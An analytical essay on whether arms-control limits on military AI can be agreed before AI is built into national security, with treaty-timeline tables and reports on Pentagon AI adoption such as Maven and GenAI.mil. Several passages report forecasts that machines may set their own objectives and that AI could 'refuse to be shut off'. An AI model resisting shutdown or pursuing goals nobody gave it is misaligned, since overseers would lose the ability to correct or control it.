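# Can restraints on AI be negotiated before it is built into national security?

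## The argument that AI restraints must come first

Arms control means agreed limits between states on developing, testing, holding, deploying or using weapons or military capabilities. Its best-known results concern nuclear weapons. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union banned test explosions in the atmosphere, limited missile defences, capped their missile launchers and, in 1987, agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles. Armed forces are still adopting artificial intelligence (AI), computer systems that do work that used to need human judgement, and this raises the issue of arms control again.

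Kissinger and Allison (2023), two veterans of American nuclear policy, argued in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (*Foreign Affairs*, 13 October) that AI is developing too fast for the long negotiations of the nuclear age, and that restraints must be in place before each country builds AI into its security apparatus.

Henry Kissinger had been national security adviser and secretary of state to Presidents Nixon and Ford. He had also negotiated the 1972 SALT treaty, the first of a series of agreements capping American and Russian nuclear weapons, as the columnist David Ignatius notes in *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger*. Kissinger was 100 when his essay came out and died less than seven weeks later, on 29 November; RealClearWorld's *Kissinger Foresaw the Power and Potential of AI* (2024) marked the anniversary of his death. Graham Allison, a Harvard professor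 of government known for a book on the Cuban missile crisis, had served the Pentagon under Reagan and Clinton. He returned to the subject in *The National Insecurity of AI* (2024).

Kissinger and Allison wrote for people in power, above all Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, whom they urged to talk privately around a summit in San Francisco that November. They argued that only the United States and China had the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most sophisticated AI models, which gave the two countries a narrow window to set guidelines. An early reply, The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war*, doubted that Washington could recruit Beijing to stop the spread of dangerous AI while aiming export controls at China.

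### The argument step by step

The case for haste fills one short paragraph. Arms control, Kissinger and Allison write, "developed over decades", and AI is spreading too quickly for that. Restraints must come "before AI is built into the security structure of each society". They then gloss the phrase: "that is, before machines begin to set their own objectives". Some experts, whom they do not name, thought this likely within five years. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

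1. Arms control took decades.
2. Within years, armed forces and intelligence services will have embedded AI. They will depend on it in their organisation, doctrine, budgets and decisions, so that removing it becomes costly.
3. Restraint is much harder to agree after embedding than before.
4. Machines may soon set their own objectives, meaning goals that no human gave them and that are not merely steps toward a goal a human gave them.
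5. So states must agree on restraints first, each at home and then with one another.

Kissinger and Allison state that arms control took decades, and they report the forecast about machine objectives. They only imply that AI will be embedded in national security within years. They never say that restraint gets harder after that, though half the conclusion depends on it. If rivals could limit military AI as easily in 2040 as in 2025, slow negotiation would be regrettable but hardly disastrous.

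Most of the treaties Kissinger and Allison list limited weapons that both sides had already built, deployed and planned around. The main exception is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without the bomb promised not to acquire it. The superpowers themselves came to depend on nuclear weapons before they agreed to limit them. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, raised this in December 2021, when he and Kissinger gave the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021). He said that Kissinger's generation had worked out its nuclear doctrines after Hiroshima, and that he wanted the conversation about AI to happen before "we do something really bad to each other". Kissinger and Allison are therefore asking states to reverse the order of events in the precedent they rely on. They may be right to ask. The nuclear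 arms race, which peaked at more than 60,000 warheads, is a reason not to wait, though it does not show that late restraint fails.

### Two events joined by "that is"

Kissinger and Allison use the words "that is" to equate AI being built into national security with machines setting their own objectives, but either could happen without the other. An army could come to depend on software that sorts satellite images, ranks targets and plans supply, while officers still set every goal the software pursues. A company with no military customers could train a system that forms its own goals.

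Slowing the embedding of AI in national security and keeping machines from setting their own objectives require different restraints. For the first, states would limit what their armed forces buy, deploy and delegate. A state that acted too late could still remove the technology, though it would be expensive. For the second, somebody would have to limit what developers train, and most developers are private companies. Acting too late on this could have worse consequences. Kissinger told The Economist in May 2023 that a point was now reachable "where the machines can refuse to be shut off", as Bove (2023) reports in Fortune.

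The paragraph contains two arguments, one about lock-in and one about loss of control, that both rest on the premise that diplomacy is slow. A reader can accept the argument about lock-in while dismissing talk of machine objectives as science fiction, or worry about control while believing that armies could give up AI as easily as they adopted it.

As worded, the sentence applies its five-year forecast only to machine objectives and gives no date for embedding. The forecast runs from October 2023 to October 2028, and three of the five years had passed by October 2026. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023), published five months before the Foreign Affairs essay, provides a rough starting point for embedding by describing many military AI systems as not yet realised.

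According to the Morning Star, Kissinger said in the May 2023 interview that AI would become a major factor in security within five years, a claim much closer to AI being built into national security. By October the same five years applied to machines setting their own objectives. At the Council on Foreign Relations in 2021, Schmidt had guessed that computers would begin to "set their own objective function" in about fifteen years, or around 2036, though he added that people disagreed. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts and probably explains some of the change.

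Kissinger also did not always mean the same thing by the phrase. In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, his first essay on AI, published in The Atlantic in June 2018, he wrote in the present tense that AI "establishes its own objectives", and his leading example was a program that had taught itself Go. A year later, in *The Metamorphosis*, he, Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher wrote that AI "does not have independently developed intent or goals". If the phrase is used as loosely as it was in 2018, the deadline had passed before he set it. The deadline can still be a forecast only if the phrase is read more strictly, for example as in the fourth premise above.

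### Three differences from nuclear weapons

Kissinger and Allison compare AI with nuclear weapons and name three differences, the last of which is speed.

Kissinger and Allison begin by noting that governments built nuclear weapons, whereas private companies are driving AI and competing fiercely with one another. They expect these firms to give national interests too little weight when trading risk against reward. A government negotiating arms control would therefore be promising to limit technology it does not own. Allison was more pessimistic the following year, writing that without a major catastrophe, Washington was unlikely to have more success in limiting AI over the next decade than it had had with social media companies. If he is right, the essay's plan to hold national discussions before international ones could stall at the national stage.

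AI also differs from nuclear weapons in physical form. Making a nuclear weapon takes a large industrial complex, and the product is an object that an inspector or a satellite can count. AI is digital. Its advances happen in people's heads and in laboratories, and outsiders can hardly see where anyone has deployed it. Kissinger and Allison think that nuclear limits emerged where each side could check on the other, so this difference threatens any attempt to negotiate limits on AI. They may overstate the difference, because AI depends on chips and data centres, which are physical even if a finished model is not. Their essay treats computing capacity as scarce enough to leave only two AI superpowers, and it calls for the government to assess continuously how much computing the training of large models takes.

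Finally, AI advances too quickly for lengthy talks. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) repeat all three differences for machine-learning researchers and explain that the state of the art may change while negotiators are still talking. This problem is separate from embedding, and starting early does not solve it. Starting early also means that diplomats write rules for a technology they understand less well.

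### Why they reject a pause or a world authority

In 2023, Elon Musk called for a six-month pause in AI development, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to abolish AI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus wanted a global governmental body to control it. Kissinger and Allison reject all three proposals because each would require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty.

Kissinger and Allison cite the failure of international control after 1945 as evidence. In 1946 President Truman sent the financier Bernard Baruch to the United Nations with a plan for an international authority that would be the only holder of atomic weapons. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, rejected it, and three years later the Soviet Union had a bomb. Britain and France also built their own, though they were allies under American protection. Kissinger and Allison draw the general rule that no great power has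 ever given up developing a technology it feared a rival might use against its survival. *The Metamorphosis*, which Kissinger co-wrote earlier, made a similar argument, calling the AI revolution unstoppable and warning that trying to halt it would cede the future to others.

The rule is about giving up development, so it leaves room for limits on deployment and use, but it is still hard to reconcile with the demand for early restraint. Fear that drives a state to develop a technology will presumably drive it to adopt the technology too, and a state that holds back early does so when it knows least about its rivals. *Controlling Tomorrow* (2019) argues that secrecy makes pre-emptive restraint, adopted before a capability is in regular military service, unusual. States keep new technologies secret so that others cannot copy them, but this also keeps each side from judging how far the other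 has come. By the time the leading state learns that another is following it, most technologies are already emerging.

*The Metamorphosis* raises an AI-specific version of this worry. If a country benefits from its rivals not knowing what its AI can do, it loses that advantage by disclosing those capabilities in negotiations. Kissinger and Allison do not answer this objection in 2023. They propose a national commission, a summit and eventually an international agency, and they trust that talks will reveal shared interests, as they did between Washington and Moscow.

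### Earlier versions of the idea

The call to act early was several years old by then, though its proponents disagreed about what restraint had to precede. In a 2018 essay, Kissinger called for a presidential commission and warned that Americans might soon find they had "started too late", but he did not say too late for what. The Arms Control Association's *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies* (2020) argued that efforts at control already lagged far behind the weaponization of AI. In their 2021 book *The Age of AI*, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher wrote that discussion had to begin before a crisis, because once one came it would be too late to start. Gardels quotes the passage in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*.

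The closest forerunner was *It is time to negotiate global treaties on artificial intelligence*, a 2021 paper from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In it, Brookings' president, John R. Allen, and Darrell West called for agreements on how states use AI in war. (Both men's job titles appear in *Policymaking and Artificial Intelligence*, the transcript of a Brookings webinar in April 2021.) They proposed that humans make the final decision on missile launches and drone attacks, that a norm bar AI algorithms from nuclear command and control, and that inspectors check compliance. They also stated the premise that Kissinger and Allison would leave out, that negotiating would be "much easier" before AI was "fully fielded and embedded in military planning".

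The Brookings piece gives no argument for its claim that restraints would be "much easier" to negotiate before AI is built into national security. That claim is also weaker than the one in Foreign Affairs, which is that restraints *need* to come first. If the Brookings claim is right, a state that waits too long will find negotiation harder but might still succeed.

In the most recent restatement of the argument, *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) write that room for restraint "narrows considerably" once developers release a capability, nuclear planners adopt it or it becomes part of biological infrastructure. They, too, stop short of saying that restraint then becomes impossible. Release by developers comes earlier than any threshold in the 2023 essay, since a company can release a model before any military uses it.

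### What counts as a restraint

Kissinger and Allison say little about the legal form their restraints should take, though the form strongly affects how long it would take to agree on them. In the broad sense, a restraint is any limit that a state accepts on its own military use or development of AI, whether through a national rule, a tacit practice or an international agreement.

A treaty becomes binding under international law in stages. A government first signs it, endorsing the text and signaling that it intends to join. Most arms control treaties then require the state to ratify, or formally consent to be bound, usually after a vote at home. The treaty starts to bind when it enters into force, often once a set number of states have ratified it. These steps can be years apart. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and, as FIIA's *Nuclear arms control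 policies and safety in artificial intelligence* notes, has still not ratified it. The treaty has never entered into force. Treaties can also end through withdrawal or expiry. The United States left the 1987 missile treaty in 2019, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads, expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement.

A political declaration is a public commitment that has no legal force and needs no ratification. In February 2023 Bonnie Jenkins, then the State Department's under secretary for arms control, proposed one with twelve norms for military AI, including that humans should always control the launch of nuclear weapons. In her Financial Times article *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now*, Anja Manuel called this a great, if limited, start.

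Confidence-building measures are even less demanding. They are voluntary steps, such as a hotline or an agreement to notify the other side of tests, that reduce misunderstanding without limiting anyone's forces. Fujimoto and Benz favour them partly because they suspect that the moment for AI arms control proper "may not be now", because governments are still working out what they want the technology for. This is nearly the opposite of Kissinger and Allison's advice, although both pairs of writers could support a hotline immediately.

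The word "decades" in the 2023 essay is just as ambiguous. It could mean the time a single treaty takes from first talks to signature or to entry into force, or the time arms control as a practice took to develop after 1945. A three-year negotiation begun by the summer of 2025 would have finished before October 2028, but a twenty-year one would have missed that deadline even if Biden and Xi had started it in San Francisco.

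## How long arms control has taken

Whether arms control takes decades depends on which of four intervals one measures:

- from a weapon's first use to the first limit on it
- from the first proposal of a limit to the opening of talks
- from the opening of talks to signature
- from signature to entry into force

The first limits on nuclear weapons came roughly two decades after their first use. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty followed 18 years later. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) describes it as the first agreement to regulate the nuclear competition between Washington and Moscow. The first caps on missile launchers came in 1972, nearly 27 years after the bombings. Manuel had this history in mind when she wrote in the Financial Times that a peaceful stability can take decades to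 establish.

The record on poison gas is more mixed. Gas killed over 100,000 people in the First World War, according to the U.S. State Department's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling*. Governments banned its use in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, ten years after the first large attacks. Several states ratified the protocol with reservations, some of them about using gas in retaliation, according to UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office. Governments tried and failed to ban production and stockpiling at a disarmament conference between 1932 and 1937. They did not agree on a treaty against possessing chemical weapons until 1993.

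Much of this time passed without anyone negotiating, so these intervals are weak evidence about how fast diplomats can work.

### Eleven agreements

The table below gives the later intervals for eleven well-known agreements. Where no conference opened the talks, the count starts from the first working paper, draft treaty or working group on the subject. The dates for the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty come from two U.S. State Department histories, *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* and *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. The dates for the hotline and SALT I come from two histories on the Federation of American Scientists website, *Hot Line Agreements* and *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The table uses commonly published dates for the start of the biological weapons talks and for all stages of the Washington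 Naval Treaty and the five newest treaties.

| Agreement and subject | Talks opened | Signed | In force | Months from talks to signature | Months from signature to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (battleships and carriers) | Nov 1921 | Feb 1922 | Aug 1923 | 3 | 18 |
| Hotline (emergency link between leaders) | Dec 1962 | June 1963 | June 1963 | 6 | 0 |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (nuclear tests in air, space and sea) | Oct 1958 | Aug 1963 | Oct 1963 | 57 | 2 |
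| Non-Proliferation Treaty (spread of nuclear weapons) | Aug 1965 | July 1968 | Mar 1970 | 34 | 20 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (full ban) | July 1969 | Apr 1972 | Mar 1975 | 33 | 35 |
| SALT I, with the ABM Treaty (missile launchers, missile defences) | Nov 1969 | May 1972 | Oct 1972 | 30 | 4 |
| INF Treaty (ground-launched missiles of intermediate range) | Nov 1981 | Dec 1987 | June 1988 | 72 | 6 |
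| START I (strategic warheads and launchers) | June 1982 | July 1991 | Dec 1994 | 109 | 40 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (full ban) | 1980 | Jan 1993 | Apr 1997 | about 154 | 51 |
| Mine Ban Treaty (anti-personnel mines) | Oct 1996 | Dec 1997 | Mar 1999 | 14 | 15 |
| New START (strategic warheads and launchers) | May 2009 | Apr 2010 | Feb 2011 | 11 | 10 |

For the eleven agreements, the median time from the start of talks to signature was 33 months. Only the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade, and it took less than two. Ratification added a median of 15 months, and the median time from the opening session to binding law was about four and a half years.

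How long ratification takes depends on the number of parliaments and the political mood in them. The hotline agreement needed no ratification and took effect the day it was signed. The General Assembly endorsed the Biological Weapons Convention by 110 votes to none. The convention still needed ratification by 22 governments, as Tuzmukhamedov notes in his introduction to the treaty, and that took almost three years. After the Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed in July 1968, Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and the US Senate adjourned without voting on the treaty.

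### The answer depends on the starting date

Four of these agreements have histories detailed enough to time in more than one way. Here are the months to signature from three different starting points:

| Agreement | From first proposal | From opening of talks | From last political breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | 14 | 6 | 6 |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 99 | 57 | 1 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 79 | 34 | 18 |
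| SALT I | 100 | 30 | 12 |
| Median | 89 | 32 | 9 |

The same four agreements took seven and a half years, under three years, or nine months, depending on when the count starts. For the test ban, someone could make diplomacy look slow by counting from the Soviet proposal of May 1955, or fast by counting from a speech that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, gave on 2 July 1963, five weeks before the signing.

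Neither end of the range is very reliable. First proposals are hard to date. FAS traces SALT to an American suggestion of January 1964, while the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* dates the first US proposal for talks almost three years later, to December 1966. Breakthroughs can be recognized only afterwards. Nobody in the spring of 1963 could have known that the test ban was weeks from completion, since the talks had broken down several times before. The opening of talks is the fairest starting point for judging a negotiation, but a government deciding whether it has time to wait should also count the years before talks begin.

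### From the Baruch Plan to the Cuban crisis

Nuclear arms control took a long time, though governments tried to start early. As the Second World War ended, Truman asked Henry Stimson, his secretary of war, what to do about the bomb. Allison recounts that Stimson recommended sharing the American monopoly with the Soviet Union and Britain, so that the three could supervise a nuclear order together. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed a United Nations commission to rid the world of atomic weapons, and the Baruch Plan followed in June 1946.

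The Baruch Plan failed mainly because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether controls or disarmament should come first, and did not trust each other. Baruch proposed an international authority with inspectors and with punishments that no great power could veto. The United States would have kept its bombs until the system worked, so Moscow would have had to open its territory and give up its own project while the Americans still had a monopoly. Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, wanted states to outlaw and destroy the weapons first and settle the controls afterwards, which would have required Washington to disarm on the strength of a promise.

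This episode complicates the argument that restraint should come first. The United States offered to put atomic energy under international control less than a year after Hiroshima, when it had only a handful of bombs and no other state had any. Starting early did not bring an agreement sooner. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed nine months later.

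Pressure to limit nuclear testing came from an accident. In March 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll in the Pacific, expecting a yield of about eight megatons. It produced about fifteen, and fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and people on a nearby atoll. In May 1955 the Soviet Union called for an end to testing in its disarmament proposals, and the UN General Assembly passed a dozen resolutions on the subject over the following years.

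Two disputes took up most of the next eight years. One was over whether a test ban should depend on progress on other arms. The Western powers insisted that it should until January 1959. In June 1961 Khrushchev reversed the Soviet position and tied the ban to general disarmament.

The other dispute, which the U.S. State Department calls the central and most persistent barrier, was over verification. The Soviet Union argued that nobody could hide a nuclear explosion, so a simple pledge would be enough. President Eisenhower replied that only the largest explosions were impossible to hide. In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries designed a monitoring system with 170 to 180 land stations and ten ships, but new American data soon showed that it would distinguish explosions from earthquakes less well than the experts had thought. On-site inspections would have to settle the doubtful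 cases. The Soviet Union would allow at most three a year, while the United States insisted on at least seven.

During the test-ban talks, the three negotiating powers stopped testing for almost three years without a treaty. The Soviet Union ended this informal moratorium on 1 September 1961, and the United States resumed tests two weeks later. The Geneva conference adjourned in January 1962 without finishing a draft.

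In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, and for thirteen days the two governments came close to nuclear war. Messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. Both sides had proposed better communications earlier that year, the Americans in April and the Soviets in July, but only as part of plans for general disarmament, and the Soviets would not separate the idea from their plan. On 12 December the United States proposed a direct communications link as a separate measure, and six months later the two governments signed an agreement to create it.

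The hotline agreement between Washington and Moscow was modest. The Aerospace Corporation's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America and the Union* (2021) reproduces the text, which provides for teleprinters at each end, a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a back-up radio circuit through Tangier. It also divides the cost of leasing the cable. The hotline was a confidence-building measure, and Kennedy, in *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, called it "a limited but practical step forward". Washington used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 to prevent Moscow from misreading the movements of the American fleet.

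The test ban came next. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev called for a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, outer space and the sea, where both sides thought their own instruments could detect cheating. He had rejected a similar Anglo-American offer the year before. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, and negotiators initialled a text ten days later. The Senate approved it by 80 to 19, and it took effect on 10 October.

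The Cuban crisis probably explains the hotline, because the two sides had the idea before October 1962 but separated it from their larger plans only after the crisis. Its effect on the test ban is less clear. The State Department attributes the short, ten-day negotiation to the "long years of discussion" before it and does not mention Cuba. Still, Khrushchev accepted in 1963 what he had refused in 1962, and no technical discovery in between explains the change.

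### Bargaining or waiting

Better preparation and more diplomats could have shortened the delay if bargaining caused it, but skilled drafting would not have helped if the governments did not yet want an agreement.

Most of the time SALT I took seems to have been spent waiting for talks to begin. The United States suggested a freeze in 1964 and pressed again in 1967. The Soviet Union agreed to talks only in mid-1968, and its invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed them. Nixon's officials then spent most of 1969 reviewing their own position. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) thinks the Soviets did not feel ready to discuss limits until they had caught up in strategic forces. The timing fits this view, since the Soviet Union passed the United States in land-based missiles before signing.

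During the two and a half years of talks that followed, the Soviet Union went from around 1,000 intercontinental missiles to around 1,500. US missile numbers stayed flat, but the United States was fitting its missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The 1972 agreement froze launchers, so the United States could keep adding warheads to the missiles it had. This record supports Kissinger and Allison better than their own word "decades" does. Thirty months is quick for arms control, but it was long enough for the competition to shift to warheads, which the agreement did not limit.

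The Non-Proliferation Treaty involved more bargaining. For about three years the main obstacle was an American plan for a nuclear force shared with NATO allies, which Moscow saw as a way to give West Germany some control over nuclear weapons. The two governments began private talks in the autumn of 1966 and tentatively agreed on the central clauses by the end of the year. Satisfying other countries took another eighteen months. Allies wanted to know how the treaty would affect NATO's defence plans, while states without nuclear weapons wanted fair access to civilian nuclear energy and some movement towards disarmament by the states that had them. The seventh version of the text went to the General Assembly's committee at the end of May 1968.

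The talks on Europe's conventional forces (troops, tanks and other non-nuclear arms) offer a cleaner comparison. NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, negotiated in Vienna from 1973 until early 1989 without producing a treaty. By then, Soviet policy had changed under Mikhail Gorbachev. New talks with a wider geographical scope opened in March 1989 and led to a treaty twenty months later, in November 1990.

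Explaining a treaty's timing by "political will" is circular if the treaty is the only evidence of that will. In these cases there is some independent evidence. The Soviet Union accepted a formula in 1963 that it had previously refused, and it joined the SALT talks after its missile programme had grown. So between the two superpowers, more of the delay came from waiting for political will than from drafting. Bargaining takes longer when many states have to agree, or when the parties want a limit they cannot check. Nobody had solved the problem of detecting small underground explosions by 1963, so the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty.

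### Talks that failed

The eleven agreements in the table are all successes, which makes arms control look faster than it is. Five other efforts belong beside them:

- The Baruch Plan produced no agreement.
- The first talks on conventional forces in Europe ran for more than fifteen years and also produced none.
- A treaty to end production of fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that bombs need, has been on the agenda since the General Assembly called for one in 1993. Negotiators in Geneva agreed on a mandate in 1995 but never on a text. The Obama administration still listed it among its aims in 2010, as Inside Justice's *U.S. Nuclear Posture Review Calls for Bolstering International Law and Institutions* (2010) records.
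- SALT II took almost seven years to negotiate. Carter and Brezhnev signed it in June 1979, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December and the United States never ratified it.
- The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which extends the 1963 ban underground, went from talks to signature in 32 months, almost exactly the median.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has been signed but is not in force, because 44 named states must ratify it first. By August 2026, nearly thirty years after it opened for signature, nine of them had no valid ratification, according to EBSCO. They included Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. Most nuclear powers have nevertheless stopped testing, so a treaty can support tacit restraint even before it takes effect.

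Adding the five makes sixteen efforts and raises the median time from the start of talks to entry into force from about four and a half years to about six, if an agreement that never took effect is counted as taking longer than any that did. Nine of the sixteen produced a signed agreement within five years of the start of talks, and seven were in force by then. The list still makes arms control look more successful than it has been, because people remember its failures less well than its treaties and because the list omits proposals that never led to talks. The current talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, are another unfinished case.

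Agreements also end. New START capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and let each inspect the other's bases. It took effect in February 2011 for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five more, which the two governments used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals with no treaty limit on their size.

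The lapse also affects how quickly new agreements can be negotiated. New START took only eleven months because negotiators could reuse definitions, counting rules and inspection practices from START I, which had taken nine years. These become less useful with each year that passes without inspections. Negotiators on military AI have nothing similar to reuse.

### Whether nuclear history is a guide at all

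One objection to these figures is that they describe the wrong technology. FIIA reports that some experts regard nuclear analogies as an irrelevant distraction from the new rules AI needs, and Allison wrote in 2024 that AI is "not just nuclear weapons 2.0" and that the differences are more salient than the similarities. He nonetheless advises strategists to consult the nuclear record, because officials in 1945 were as confused as those of today and still found interests they shared with a mortal enemy. Washington, for example, had reason to want Moscow to keep tight control of its weapons by fitting warheads with electronic locks, like those that kept American warheads from being used without the president's authority.

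FIIA takes a middle position. It holds that the debate has relied too heavily on the arms race and neglected other parts of the record, such as small reciprocal steps that rivals take to lower a shared risk. This view is sensible and fits the evidence on timing, since the hotline went from first proposal to legal effect faster than the other nuclear agreements.

Ferguson calls the comparison with nuclear fission "admittedly imperfect" but uses it to argue that AI talks could come sooner. The Soviets put off negotiating while they were behind, but he argues that China needs to negotiate because it is behind and has to fear that the United States will use its lead. Both policies make sense for a weaker power, so we cannot predict which one China will choose from the Soviet precedent alone.

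Rejecting the nuclear analogy gives little reason for optimism, though. Kissinger and Allison drew "decades" from nuclear history, so their premise loses most of its support without the analogy, but that doesn't show AI talks would be quick. Negotiating times for the non-nuclear agreements in the table vary at least as much as for the nuclear ones, from three months at the Washington conference to thirteen years for chemical weapons.

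Governments that want an arms control agreement have usually needed about three years to sign one. Getting from a new weapon to the first serious limit on it has taken much longer, and most of that time was spent waiting for political conditions that diplomats could not control. In the best-known case, the wait ended after a near-catastrophe. A government that plans to wait for favorable politics before negotiating over AI is accepting the risk that it will take a disaster to create them.

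The five years Kissinger and Allison gave end in October 2028. Three of the sixteen efforts went from opening session to legal force in under two years: the Washington Naval Treaty, the hotline and New START. The Washington treaty limited battleships, which could be counted from shore. The hotline agreement did not limit any weapons, and New START's negotiators could use START I as a model.

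## How far AI is already embedded in national security

Building AI "into the security structure" of a society, as Kissinger and Allison put it, could mean anything from a pilot project to a war plan. An army that is trying out a chatbot can drop it next month, but one that has scrapped its older systems, retrained its officers and planned its wars around AI would have to rebuild much of itself before it could give AI up. The United States and China are somewhere in between, and further along in some kinds of work than in others.

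### Five degrees of embedding

| Degree | What an outsider can look for |
|---|---|
| Trial use | A contract with an end date, a small group of testers, money from an experimental fund |
| Routine use in staff work and intelligence | Regular users in many units; AI output that reaches decision-makers through ordinary channels |
| Use in targeting | Strikes in a real war on targets that software proposed |
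| Organisations, careers and budgets built around AI | A command or office, a job specialty, a budget line that continues from year to year |
| Plans that fail without AI | No older system or manual staff to fall back on; no exercises without AI |

AI generally gets harder to remove further down the table, but armed forces can skip rows. For example, a ministry can set up a command for a technology that barely works. Targeting has its own row mainly because mistakes there kill people. An air force that used AI for targeting in one campaign might still manage without it in the next. War plans are secret, so outsiders can judge only from indirect signs whether a plan would fail without AI.

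The table gives a lot of weight to organisation. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) does too, quoting Anthony King's complaint in his book *AI, Automation, and War* that writers have fetishised the technology and ignored its organisational side.

### The United States

In a memorandum of 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, made it policy to embed AI in the military. Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and wanted the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. He also started seven projects, including one to develop AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". He wrote that officials had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh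 the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI research means how reliably a system does what people intend.

Much of what Hegseth's memorandum orders may never happen, but one order could by itself create dependence on AI. Exercises that do not meaningfully include AI and autonomous systems will have their funding reviewed. If Hegseth enforces this, units will practise less and less without AI.

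AI is used most widely in staff work. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its employees commercial AI models. The Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* reports that 1.3 million people used it in the first five months and sent "tens of millions of prompts". That is roughly 15 to 75 prompts each, or at most about four a week, so the average user relied on it little. *Cameron Stanley: Pentagon Plans to Bring New Models to GenAI.mil* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the platform had 1.7 million users by July, which is more than half of the department's three million personnel.

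Some of the intelligence work is closer to the fighting. Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reports testimony to Congress by Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command. He said his troops used AI "bots" during the war with Iran to turn top secret intelligence into a version classified only as secret. The conversion took seconds, he said, and made the intelligence easier to share with drone operators.

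The main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, which every American combatant command has. Maven began in April 2017 as a project to analyse drone footage with machine learning. Google, the original partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the software company Palantir took over. The platform now draws on more than 150 data sources, outlines possible targets on a screen and recommends a weapon for each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*.

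Maven also shows the clearest signs of dependence:

- Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered in March 2026 that Maven become a "program of record" by the end of September. This status gives a system stable, long-term funding. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, quotes him as wanting "AI-enabled decision-making as the cornerstone of our strategy".
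- Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, the Pentagon's AI chief told Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*.
- It now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting as well, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley: Pentagon Finding More Uses for Maven*.
- More than 100,000 personnel use it, a Pentagon official said in September, as Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports. The Marine Corps widened its licences on 1 October, according to Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*.

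The user counts for Maven are somewhat doubtful because they conflict. Tom's Hardware reported 20,000 active users in the spring of 2026, four times as many as in March 2024, which implies about 5,000 then. Palantir's chief technology officer told Congress in 2024 that Maven had "tens of thousands". Officials and the company are probably counting different things, such as accounts and active users. The retired systems are better evidence of how embedded Maven is, because an armed force that wanted to give it up would have to bring them back or buy something else.

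The Pentagon has already tried to remove one piece of AI. Its Maven system used Anthropic's model Claude. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies, excluding Anthropic* (2026) notes that, among GenAI.mil's original partners, only Anthropic's models had reached the department's classified work. The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026) reports that, after a dispute over limits on military use, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred itself and its contractors from using the company's tools. By May it had agreements with seven other companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on its classified networks, and Oracle soon became the eighth. The Pentagon was willing to give up a supplier, even in wartime, but it then bought the same kind of technology from eight others, which suggests that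 it is much more committed to AI than to any one company.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. Like other combatant commands, it would plan and run operations, but it would also have "service-like authorities". The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress* explains that these would give it control over people, money and how equipment is bought. Its portfolio would include drones, AI, and command and control systems.

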